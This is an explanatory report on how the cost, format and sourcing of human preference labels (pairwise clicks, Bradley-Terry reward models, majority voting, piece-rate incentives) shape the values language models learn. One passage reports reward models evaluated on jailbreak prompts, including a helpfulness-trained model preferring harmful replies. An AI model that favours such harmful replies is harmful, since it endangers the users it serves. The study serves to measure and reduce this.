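# How annotation costs shape the human values that AI models learn

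## How human judgements train a model, and what they cost

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its longest training stage, pretraining, uses enormous amounts of existing text. A pretrained model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further in a second stage, post-training. This stage relies heavily on annotation, which is human or machine judgement attached to data so that a model can learn from it. The people who supply these judgements are called annotators. Developers pay them by the task or by the hour, often through a vendor, a company that recruits and manages them.

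A developer who buys annotation must decide how many judgements to buy, from whom, on which questions and in what form. Each choice affects the cost and limits what the model can learn about what people want from it.

### From a click to a model's behaviour

The best-known way of using these judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Nathan Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow users' requests, normally by supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to reproduce good answers to a set of prompts. Then they collect human preferences and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they score the first model's answers with the reward model and adjust the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

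Suppose someone asks a model how to tell a colleague that his report isn't good enough. The model writes two answers, one blunt and one gentle, and an annotator chooses the gentle one. Her choice is a pairwise comparison, a judgement of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. The preference dataset stores it as a row containing the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not her reasons. She may have chosen the gentle answer because it was kind, or just because it was shorter.

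The reward model has to turn many thousands of such rows into scores. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, describes the usual construction, a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and its answer. The link between scores and clicks is a rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score $r_A$ and answer B has score $r_B$, the probability that a judge prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

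$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises A's chance to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88%, and a lead of 3 to 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. This penalty is about 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2 and about 2.13 when it trails by 2, so the model learns most from the pairs it gets badly wrong.

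The rule rests on the strong assumption that each answer has one underlying strength, the same for everybody, and that people's actual choices are noisy readings of it. If 70 out of 100 annotators prefer the gentle answer to the blunt one, the best-fitting lead in strength is $\ln(70/30)$, or about 0.85. The lead is the same whether all 100 people are mildly inclined towards gentleness, or 70 always want gentleness and 30 always want bluntness. In the second case, the rule treats the minority's settled preference as noise.

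It also cannot represent circular preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on the same material lists several ways real preferences break the theory behind a single score: they drift during and after labelling, depend on framing, can be circular when the choice is complex, and have many dimensions. He still considers Bradley-Terry a useful approximation that often works well. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, also kept Bradley-Terry when they built a set of 40 million preference pairs at Skywork AI. They expected circular preferences, especially in subjective tasks and where groups of annotators disagree, but used it for simplicity and because most open reward models do.

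Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the preference pairs. DPO scores an answer by how much more probable it is under the model being trained than under a frozen copy made before DPO began, then uses these scores in the same logistic rule. This removes a training stage but keeps the same assumption about the judges.

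### The price of one judgement

Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, estimates that a piece of human preference data in 2026 costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt. AI feedback, in which a language model judges in place of a person, costs under one cent. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, find a similar gap. They divide the amount a 2022 project paid crowdworkers, at least $60,000, by the roughly 39,000 to 45,000 examples it produced, and settle on $1.30 per example as a cautious estimate of what a buyer would pay for labour today. Their machine-made examples cost between one and two cents each, including both writing the conversation and judging it.

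The Skywork team's figure is lower, at $0.10 to $0.70 per human-annotated pair. The team used fewer than 20 trained annotators, language models checked many of the answers in advance to speed up the work, and several of the paper's authors annotated without pay. The figure is therefore not a reliable guide to what a vendor would charge a company for the same work.

These prices differ mostly because of how long the work takes and how much workers are paid. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) itemises the cost of a simple task, marking hate speech in TikTok comments. The researchers paid workers on the recruitment platform Prolific £234 at £9 an hour for 26 hours of work, or about 19 seconds for each of 5,000 comments. Prolific's fee added £77.92, a third of the pay, bringing the total to 8.3 US cents a label. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, about a tenth of a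 cent each.

Comparing two long answers takes longer than spotting an insult. In the Skywork project, comparing one pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. Experts also cost more per minute. Sacra, a research firm, puts average expert earnings at the vendor Mercor above $85 an hour, with 60–70% of customers' spending going to the contractors and the rest covering Mercor's costs and profit. At those rates, an expert earns about $7 for a five-minute judgement, and the customer pays $10 to $12. That reaches Lambert's upper figure, without including the cost of checking the work.

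Liu and colleagues at Skywork found, however, that more careful checking produced a better reward model. They tested three levels of care by training a reward model on the results of each. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their work raised the model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. Adding notes on what a good answer to that prompt needed increased the gain to 1.1 points, and a full protocol with search engines and AI assistants increased it to 3.2. Annotators must be paid for the time they spend looking things up, so a price per label is hard to interpret without knowing how much care it covers.

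Like labels that require expertise, labels in a language for which a vendor has few qualified speakers should cost more, because the vendor must recruit before it can sell. The price gap between human and machine labels is likely to widen over time. Lambert argues that human labour costs stay roughly constant while the price of a given level of model performance keeps falling.

### What a contract buys

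Large buyers order labels in bulk. In *Preference Data*, Lambert describes a typical smaller contract, drawing on his experience commissioning human data at the AI company Hugging Face. It costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. At $1 to $10 a label, that would buy between 50,000 and 500,000 judgements.

Before any data arrives, the buyer and vendor agree on written instructions, often long documents full of priorities and corner cases. In the first weeks, annotators learn what the buyer means while the buyer finds gaps in the instructions, so the buyer discards a larger share of the early batches. If a buyer throws out a third of the labels, each remaining label costs 50% more. Buyers hope the data will visibly improve the model by week four or five. Deliveries continue even if it doesn't, and Lambert thinks it likely that developers have "wasted" millions of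 dollars on datasets that never reached a final model.

Time constrains these contracts as much as money does. Preference data works best when the candidate answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, so labels become less useful as the model changes. Vendors book their workers weeks ahead, especially for mathematics and programming, and favour customers with large budgets or famous names. A small team that realises in week five that it forgot to ask about something cannot easily collect the missing data. Many newcomers use AI feedback or someone else's reward model instead of collecting human preferences themselves.

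### Four decisions that a budget forces

A developer first has to choose a feedback format, the form in which annotators record a judgement. They might click on the better of two answers, give a rating, write a reason or rewrite the answer. A click records far less than a written reason. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) assumes, rather than measures, that full written answers typically cost more than preference pairs or automatic checks. The assumption is consistent with writing taking more paid time. Lambert calls the pairwise comparison "a convention, not a law" and points to alternatives, such as marking individual words or writing critiques, that give more information but are harder to collect.

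Cost also depends on the annotator pool, the set of people from whom a dataset's judgements come. An hour of Mercor's expert pay would cover about seven hours at the Prolific rate. Breadth also adds to the cost, because a developer must put the same pair to several people to find out whether they disagree about it. Five opinions on one pair cost as much as one opinion on five pairs, so anyone who measures progress by the number of labelled pairs will see the extra opinions as a loss.

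The price of a judgement also depends on the task. Where a known answer or a unit test exists, a developer can use a verifiable reward, a training signal from an automatic check, and the judgement is nearly free. No such check exists for advice on a family quarrel. The Skywork annotators prioritised "objective" and uncontroversial pairs, partly because language models could verify those in bulk and partly because many other pairs gave no clear signal. When an annotator could not tell which answer was better, the team discarded the pair. By the team's estimate, 74% of the pairs in the collection are low in controversy and 6% are high, and information-seeking and coding make up over 70% of the collection. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol may miss minority preferences.

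The last decision is whether to collect new data. The Skywork team first tried generating new answers to existing prompts, but found that this did not scale within its budget. It instead gathered public preference data from more than 40 sources. Cost was one of three reasons the team gave; it also wanted a method that could handle messy data, and wanted to show how much value old datasets still held. Over 95% of the resulting pairs are in English and about 2.5% are in Chinese. Reused data keeps the earlier collectors' choices of format, annotators and tasks, including choices they made to save money.

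### Encoded values, and how a dataset leaves one out

In this report, an encoded value is a standard that the trained model applies consistently when preferring some answers to others. Consistency distinguishes it from an accident of wording. For example, a model has encoded neither candour nor tact if it favours candour in one reply and tact in the next for no reason to do with the situation.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's values through the stances it takes. The study asks a model 550 value-laden questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, five times each. GPT-4o then judges whether each reply supports the topic, opposes it or stays neutral, and the average across a topic's questions is the measure of the model's value on it. This method covers political and moral positions well enough, but it would miss a preference for brevity or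 a habit of deferring to the user, which also count as encoded values under the definition above.

A value can be missing from a dataset even though nobody rejected it. The annotator comparing the two answers about the colleague's report might live where people route such criticism through a respected senior, and she might think that is plainly the right way. If neither answer mentions it and she picks the gentle one, the dataset doesn't record her view. Hiring a thousand more annotators who share that view wouldn't add it to the dataset as long as they judge the same two answers.

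Bhatia and colleagues examined two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and found that the chosen and rejected answers differed in length, tone and style but mostly took similar stances. Training on these pairs barely moved the models' positions. The researchers then generated pairs for 9,453 prompts in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. Training on those pairs with DPO shifted the models' stances considerably, while PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, still left them almost unchanged. So the training method matters, but the answers in the ordinary datasets also gave annotators little chance to express a position.

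Values can be lost at other points too. A dataset with no prompts about grief will contain no preferences about how to speak to grieving people. A rule that discards pairs that annotators can't decide between removes the cases where two defensible values conflict.

### A causal chain and its rivals

This suggests that a limited budget pushes developers towards particular design choices, that those choices determine what the labels can contain, and that the labels shape how the model behaves. Each step needs its own evidence, because any of them could be weak.

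Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the link from labels to behaviour fairly cleanly in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers, and trained models on mixtures running from 0% to 100% of one group's answers, in steps of ten percentage points. On the questions that training covered, models answering directly favoured the answers of the group with the larger share more strongly than the data did. Letting the models reason first reduced this exaggeration, but they still favoured that group's answers. Training could therefore amplify an imbalance that no developer intended. However, the experiment used multiple-choice answers picked because they conflict, and most pairs in ordinary preference datasets contain no such conflict.

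Company policy is the most obvious alternative to cost as an explanation. A developer may instruct annotators to reward neutrality, or to ignore a consideration, regardless of budget. Outsiders can rarely check this because companies usually keep their labelling instructions private.

Habit is another reason that training discards detail from human judgements. Anthropic's early annotators recorded their preferences on an eight-point scale, but the training used only which response they preferred. The company had already paid for the extra detail, so the price of annotation cannot explain why the reward model was not trained on it.

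Of the other influences on a model's values, pretraining may be the hardest to separate from annotation costs. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models built on two families of language model, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. When the reward models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored variants of "Freedom" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. In the researchers' own training runs, the difference shrank as they added data, but it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more to bring it under control. With a third base model, Qwen, a gap remained even with that much data.

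Cost still matters despite that result. At Lambert's prices, 100,000 human labels cost at least $100,000 and possibly over $1 million, while the same number of AI labels costs less than $1,000. If the threshold holds more widely, a developer with a small budget for human labels will end up with a model that keeps more of the base model's existing leanings. Bhatia and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage, sets most of a model's stances, and one of the two fine-tuning datasets they used, Alpaca, is machine-written.

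Cheap AI labels offer one way to tell the explanations apart. They cost under a cent each, so a developer can afford to collect judgements on almost any subject, in almost any format. If the same values are still missing from datasets built with AI labels, price is probably not the reason. The test is imperfect because AI judges have their own biases. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data has little noise but a lot of bias.

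## Theory: what a fixed budget can record

An annotator who makes no mistakes can still convey only as much information as her form can record. Information theory measures this capacity in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A form with $k$ possible entries carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits, a maximum it reaches only when all the entries are equally likely. A choice between two answers therefore carries at most 1 bit, and an eight-point scale, like the one Anthropic's early annotators used, carries at most 3. Five attributes, each rated on a five-point scale, carry at most $5 \times \log_2 5 \approx 11.6$ bits, and much less if annotators who like an answer rate it higher on every attribute.

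Mistakes lower these figures quickly. If annotators click the answer they don't prefer one time in five, each click carries at most 0.28 bits about their preference.

### The same $10,000 in different formats

At a wage of $20 an hour, excluding the vendor's margin, a budget of $10,000 pays for 500 hours. The times in the table are plausible assumptions, not measurements.

| Format | Minutes each | Number for $10,000 | What stays unrecorded |
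|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two answers | 2 | 15,000 | The reason for the choice, its strength, and whether either answer was any good |
| Choice with a written reason | 6 | 5,000 | Opinions on another 10,000 pairs, and motives the annotator can't put into words |
| Full answer written by the annotator | 30 | 1,000 | Which other answers she would have accepted, and how many people would agree with her |

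The missing reason is the most serious gap, because a reward model has to apply each judgement to prompts that nobody labelled. It could learn to favour either kindness or brevity from a click on the gentle reply about the colleague's report. In principle, clicks can distinguish the two if the developer buys enough pairs in which the kinder answer is the longer one. If the kinder answer is nearly always the shorter one, the clicks fit both explanations equally well, and collecting ten thousand more from similar pairs won't help.

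Asking for a written reason addresses the problem directly but triples the time per comparison. Counting bits gives a rough idea of when this is worthwhile. If the reasons fall into four equally common kinds, each adds 2 bits to the 1 bit of the click, so 5,000 comparisons at 3 bits match 15,000 at 1 bit. With sixteen equally common kinds, the smaller dataset holds at most 25,000 bits. This calculation treats a bit about motives as worth the same as a bit about which answer won, which is debatable, and people's stated reasons aren't always their real ones. The usual Bradley-Terry training also can't use reasons, so a developer who pays for them and trains this way wastes two thirds of the budget.

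A full written answer, unlike a click, can show the model a kind of reply that neither candidate contained. An annotator who would pass criticism through a respected senior can write a reply that does so. But written answers give less coverage for the same budget. A thousand of them spread over a hundred subjects leave ten per subject.

Finer scales may collect more information per minute of annotation, but they don't guarantee a better estimate. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) explains why. A score with 100 possible values can carry up to 6.6 bits, and a comparison can be worked out from two scores but not the other way round. However, people don't make comparisons by subtracting scores in their heads, and they may compare more reliably than they score. In the models that *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) analyses, the error shrinks at the same rate in both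 formats as measurements accumulate, so the better format is the one people answer with less noise.

Strength of preference is harder to measure. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) notes that annotators often don't know how to rate an answer's success numerically, and instead asks them what they would pay for the better answer. Money is an awkward unit because a poor person who cares a great deal may offer less than a rich person who hardly cares.

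Rankings don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another, and collecting more rankings doesn't make up for this. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, prove that even with unlimited, error-free rankings, it can be impossible to get close to the best result. For example, one way of answering might be slightly better than a consistently decent alternative nine times in ten, but disastrous the tenth time. Rankings favour the risky one 90% of the time, however bad its failures are.

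### More people or more questions

Suppose every label is a click and only the number of people who judge each pair varies. Suppose also that 20% of people prefer blunt answers, the other 80% prefer gentle ones, and $10,000 buys 10,000 labels at $1 each, the bottom of Lambert's price range.

With one label on each of 10,000 pairs, about 2,000 labels will favour bluntness. The count would be the same if everybody wanted gentleness but one click in five was a mistake, so the developer can't tell disagreement from error using the labels alone. Recording an annotator number with each label would help, since somebody who chooses the blunt answer fifty times in a row isn't doing so by mistake.

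The traditional remedy is to buy several labels per pair and keep the majority's choice. Three labels per pair cover 3,333 pairs, and the minority view wins on $3(0.2)^2(0.8) + (0.2)^3 = 10.4\%$ of them. Five labels per pair cover 2,000 pairs, and the minority view wins on 5.8%. This is an improvement if the 20% are mistaken, but otherwise the developer discards most of the minority opinions it paid for.

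Voting also changes what the reward model learns. Training on individual labels gives a Bradley-Terry score gap between gentle and blunt of $\ln(80/20) = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Training on majority votes raises the gap to 2.15 with three labels per vote and 2.79 with five. Collapsing the labels into votes therefore makes the reward model overstate the public's preference for gentleness.

The gap between two answers' reward scores depends only on how many people prefer each answer, not on how strongly they prefer it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates this with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −1 to 80% of users and +20 to the other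 20%. Mentioning the grant is then worth +3.2 on average, yet the reward model scores the answer without it 1.39 higher. If the information were worth +200 to the poorer students, the gap would still be 1.39.

Ten labels on each of 1,000 pairs show the minority more clearly. At least two annotators dissent on 62% of pairs. If everybody agreed but made mistakes 5% of the time, that would happen on only 9% of pairs, so a developer who knows the error rate from control questions can tell real disagreement from carelessness. But 9,000 pairs that could have had one label each then get none.

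Dissent on this scale is plausible. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples. Pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases.

Counting dissenters still doesn't show which views go together. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more answers. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. Every pair splits 50/50 in both populations, so they look identical if each person makes only one comparison, although B is everyone's middle choice in the first and A is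 in the second.

### Why the statistical advice conflicts

Statisticians have studied the choice between more items and more raters mainly for test sets, which developers use to compare finished models. Their recommendations look contradictory.

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) favour rating more items over collecting more ratings per item. They had professional translators mark errors in machine translations of 181 documents, with seven translators for English to German and six for English to Chinese. Three people rated each document, which produced nearly 140,000 ratings of short segments. The researchers simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, and measured how often a repeat study preserved every significant difference between systems found in the original. One rating on each of $n$ documents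 gave consistently more stable rankings than two ratings on each of $n/2$. The researchers warn that their raters were experts and that other tasks may have a different balance of noise.

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove a similar result for deciding which of two yes-or-no classifiers is more accurate. Suppose each label is correct with probability $q$. The better classifier's expected lead on the test is then proportional to $2q - 1$. A majority vote of three labels multiplies that lead by $1 + 2q(1-q)$, which never exceeds 1.5. Labeling three times as many items once each, for the same money, improves the ratio of signal to noise by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, so labeling new items is better. This comparison is only the intuition. The full proof covers large budgets, and a numerical search over nearly five billion settings found no exception at small ones.

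On the other side, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, favour more raters. They fitted statistical distributions to real ratings, including toxicity ratings from five people for each of 107,620 social media comments, and used them to simulate any number of raters. They then tested how much data a significance test needs to distinguish a simulated model that answers just as people do from one with a small distortion. When the measure was the distance between a model's average rating and people's average rating, it helped to spend a fixed budget on fewer items with more ratings each, up to 100 per item. Even with 1,000 items, the test needed at least 25 raters on each. When the measure was the number of items on which one model came closer to people's ratings, more items with fewer raters worked better.

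In a follow-up, *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest budget that would reveal a planted difference between two simulated models, and the best design depended heavily on the measure. For accuracy against the majority label, it used one or two raters per item on three datasets about toxicity, safety and offensiveness. For distance from the full spread of opinion, it used 80 to 140 raters per item and needed at most half as many labels in total. On the safety data, this second design used 500 labels at 80 per conversation, which covers about six conversations. That is enough in a simulation that draws every item from the same distribution, but a developer who wants to know how people feel about grief, taxes and medical advice would need more.

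These simulations treated every rating as if it came from a new person. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) instead resampled real raters together with their habits. On the toxicity data, the budget needed for accuracy rose from 500 labels to 2,500 when the simulation kept together the batches of comments that the same people had rated, though one rater per comment remained the best design. On the safety data, where all 123 raters had judged all 350 conversations, 40 raters per item worked best even for accuracy, so one rater per item isn't always the best design for accuracy.

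Most of the conflict comes from a difference in what these researchers want to estimate. Suppose the target is an average over all pairs, such as the share of judgements that favour gentleness. With $N$ pairs and $K$ different people on each, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{pairs}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{people}}}{NK}$$

A fixed budget sets $NK$, so only the first term can shrink, and it is smallest with one label per pair. But extra pairs don't help measure how opinion splits on a particular pair. In the 80/20 example, the standard error of the minority's share is 40 percentage points with one label, 13 with ten and 4 with a hundred. At a hundred labels per pair, $10,000 covers only 100 pairs. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) likewise recommend buying more items to check a model against the majority and more raters to capture the range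 of opinion.

In their theorem, Dorner and Hardt define the correct label as the one that a majority of the whole crowd would give. Under that definition a dissenter is always wrong, so their finding that one label per item is enough can't show that dissent is unimportant. They say that studying disagreement takes several labels per item, and suggest collecting these on a small sample before settling the labeling instructions.

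The formula also assumes that a different person gives each label, but no vendor works this way. A team of five has a 33% chance of including nobody from the 20% minority, no matter how many pairs it judges. Recruiting more people is therefore a separate expense from buying more pairs or more labels per pair.

It is less clear how this advice applies to training data. The earlier studies that Dorner and Hardt cite had mixed results. Repeat labels helped some decision trees when the labels were very noisy, while new items worked better for fine-tuning language models. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) examined a related choice across five yes-or-no tasks, with good labels priced at $1 and weak ones at 10 cents. Buying only weak labels worked best for budgets up to $64, and buying only good ones worked best above $1,024, with a mixture best in between. Those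 tasks have known answers, but for advice on a family quarrel, a developer can't say which labels are weak without first deciding whose view counts.

### Effort moves to what the buyer measures

So far the annotator has worked at a steady pace and reported what she thought, but her pay can change both. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled a worker who divides her effort between tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A teacher whose bonus depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity.

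Take one measured task and one unmeasured task. Let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be what a little more effort on each is worth to the employer. Let $C_{12}$ be how much work on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and let $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ be how quickly each task becomes more tiring by itself. The employer's best bonus rate for the measured task is

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma_1^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

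The denominator accounts for the worker's dislike of uncertain pay, where $r$ is her aversion to risk and $\sigma_1^2$ is the noise in the measurement. If care is worth twice as much as speed ($B_1 = 1$, $B_2 = 2$) and $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is one half, the numerator is zero. The employer should then pay a flat wage, because any bonus for speed would lose as much value in care as it gained in speed.

Annotation paid by the piece fits this model well. At 67 cents a comparison, an annotator who takes two minutes earns about $20 an hour, and one who takes one minute earns about $40. The buyer can count comparisons but can't see whether the annotator read both answers to the end. Many buyers therefore check labels against each other to catch carelessness, but this can also discourage honest disagreement. Suppose a vendor pays a 10-cent bonus whenever an annotator matches a randomly chosen colleague.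 On a pair where annotators split 80/20, someone with the majority view expects a bonus of 8 cents from an honest answer, while someone with the minority view expects 2. She can raise her expected bonus to 8 cents by choosing the answer she thinks most others will choose, so reporting her own view costs her 6 cents.

Hourly pay removes the piece rate, but the incentive remains if supervisors track speed or drop people with low agreement scores. The model also allows for workers who willingly put in some effort at a flat wage, such as those who take pride in their work. It predicts the direction of the shift but not its size, which depends on how people respond to pay. Written reasons may also help here, because they give the buyer some evidence of care.

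The damage to encoded values depends on how annotators save time. If three in ten labels are random clicks, an 80/20 split becomes 71/29 in the data and the score gap falls from 1.39 to 0.90, but the gentler answer still scores higher. A consistent shortcut is worse. If hurried annotators always choose the longer answer, the reward model will learn to prefer longer answers, even though none of the annotators do.

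### A reward model as an election

Fitting one score to many people's choices amounts to holding an election, and Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out which voting rule it follows. When different people's comparisons go into one Bradley-Terry model, the scores rank answers by their Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. Here an answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the other answers. The reason is visible in the condition for the best fit, leaving aside a small correction that keeps the scores finite:

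$$\sum_{b}\sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b} p(a \succ b)$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for answer $a$, and the right side is the number $a$ actually gets. Since the left side rises with $r_a$, answers with more wins get higher scores.

This can go against the majority. Suppose there is an evasive reply as well as the blunt and gentle ones, and 60% of people rank them blunt, gentle, evasive, while 40% rank them gentle, evasive, blunt. The blunt reply beats each of the others by 60 to 40, for a Borda count of 0.6. The gentle reply loses to the blunt one but beats the evasive one every time, so it has the highest count, 0.7. The fitted model predicts that about 58% of people prefer gentle to blunt, though 60% prefer blunt. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes Borda as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support.

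Without the evasive reply, bluntness wins. The winning values therefore depend partly on which candidate answers the developer generated. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists a related weakness, that adding near-copies of an answer can change the winner. A developer who saves money by sampling all its candidates from one model is likely to get many near-copies.

The rule does no harm when disagreement is well-behaved noise with the same distribution for every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores then rank answers by their average value to people. The Pell Grant case doesn't meet that condition, because opinions vary far more about the grant than about other content. They also prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They don't see this as purely a defect, since a rule that favored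 the strongest feelings could give extremists control.

Paid annotation departs from the theorem's assumptions, which are unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn at random from all possible answers, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. An ordinary preference dataset has two answers per prompt and often one label. Most of the comparison is then between kinds of answer across prompts, with the reward model treating answers of the same kind as similar, and the Borda count indicates the model's tendency rather than its exact output. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that RLHF respects pairwise majorities when one person labels each comparison. But if the result refers to the recorded labels, each "majority" is one person's opinion, and the result offers little protection to the majority view of the wider public.

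Less flexible reward models can do worse than Borda. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a proof that a Bradley-Terry model whose scores are linear in an answer's features can misrank two answers even when every voter agrees on which is better. The proof uses two almost identical answers, so the practical harm may be small. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff*, reweighting the training loss can fix this, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) mentions a similar fix for near-copies. Neither fix requires a new kind of question for annotators, so a developer who keeps the standard loss does so more from habit than to save on annotation.

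An experiment on real paid labels supports the same point. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, annotators judged half the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was less harmful. Training usually pools the two halves without recording which instruction applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into a harmful reply. The model trained on the helpfulness half preferred the harmful reply to a safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on the harmlessness half and 25.1% for the pooled model. They then trained a model on the same pooled labels to output a range of scores for each answer, and judged each answer by the low end of its range. This lowered the pooled model's rate from 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Much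 of the conflict between the two instructions could therefore be recovered from the existing labels, without paying for new ones.

The last training step can remove what remains of a minority view. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) notes that RLHF without regularization, a penalty for straying from the starting model, always gives the answer with the highest Borda count. Ordinary training includes the penalty, but the result depends heavily on its weight. Suppose the starting model gives blunt and gentle answers equally often, and gentle answers earn $\ln 4$ more reward. With a penalty weight of 1, the ideal trained model gives gentle answers four times as often as blunt ones, which matches the public. With a weight of 0.1, a common setting in DPO, it gives them $4^{10}$, or about a million, times as often.

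Borda voting also rewards tactical lying. If the 60% who favour bluntness claimed to prefer the evasive reply to the gentle one, the gentle reply's count would fall from 0.7 to 0.4 and the blunt reply would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that annotators have an incentive to misreport. The incentive looks weak for paid annotators, because one person's labels are a tiny share of the total, she rarely knows which other answers are in play, and she may never use the finished model. A bonus for agreeing with colleagues gives her a more immediate reason to misreport, and it pushes her towards the majority.

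## Dataset documentation: who was asked, and in what format

Developers' papers show how teams settled these trade-offs, and occasionally why. They are good evidence of what a team did and of the reasons it was willing to publish, but weaker evidence about the alternatives. Teams seldom describe the options they rejected, and they hardly ever train a second model to test a different choice.

Four projects published enough detail to compare. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains how OpenAI made InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the Anthropic project that produced HH-RLHF. Meta's researchers document a much larger collection in *Llama 2* (2023). Skywork-Reward-V2, by Liu and colleagues,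 is the only recent project of the four. The models from the other three are outdated, but companies have since published little that is as detailed.

| Project | Annotators | Countries and languages | Format | Judges per comparison | Pay | Judgements released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 40 contractors | Mostly the US and Southeast Asia; about 96% English | Ranking of 4 to 9 answers, with a 1–7 rating and yes-or-no flags | Usually one | No figure; 17 of 19 surveyed called it fair | No |
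| Helpful and Harmless | About 20 people gave some 80% of the data | US; English | Choice between two answers, with strength | One, who also wrote the prompt | Well above California's minimum wage | Yes, as chosen and rejected answers |
| Llama 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Choice between two answers, with four degrees of strength | One, who also wrote the prompt | Not stated | No |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Fewer than 20, plus language models | Over 95% English | Choice between two answers | Several machine votes on machine-labelled pairs | $0.10 to $0.70 per human-labelled pair; some authors unpaid | Reward models only |

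### One judge per comparison

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI are the most explicit about cost, writing that most comparisons had a single labeller "for cost reasons". They add that several labels per example could have shown where contractors disagree, and so where one model is unlikely to suit all of them.

It is hard to tell how much information about disagreement the team lost by collecting single labels. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the team must have shown some items to more than one person. But that average would result if every comparison split the contractors 84 to 16, or if they were unanimous on about 45% of comparisons and evenly divided on the rest. In the second case, the disagreement is concentrated in particular prompts, which a developer might want to handle differently, but single labels don't show which prompts those are.

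Despite the "cost reasons," presumably OpenAI could have paid for a second opinion on every ranking but preferred to spend the money elsewhere. Ouyang and colleagues call the cost of alignment modest next to pretraining. Data collection and computing together cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on training GPT-3, the underlying model, and the two main training runs used less than 2% as much computation. Second opinions would have roughly doubled only one part of that cost.

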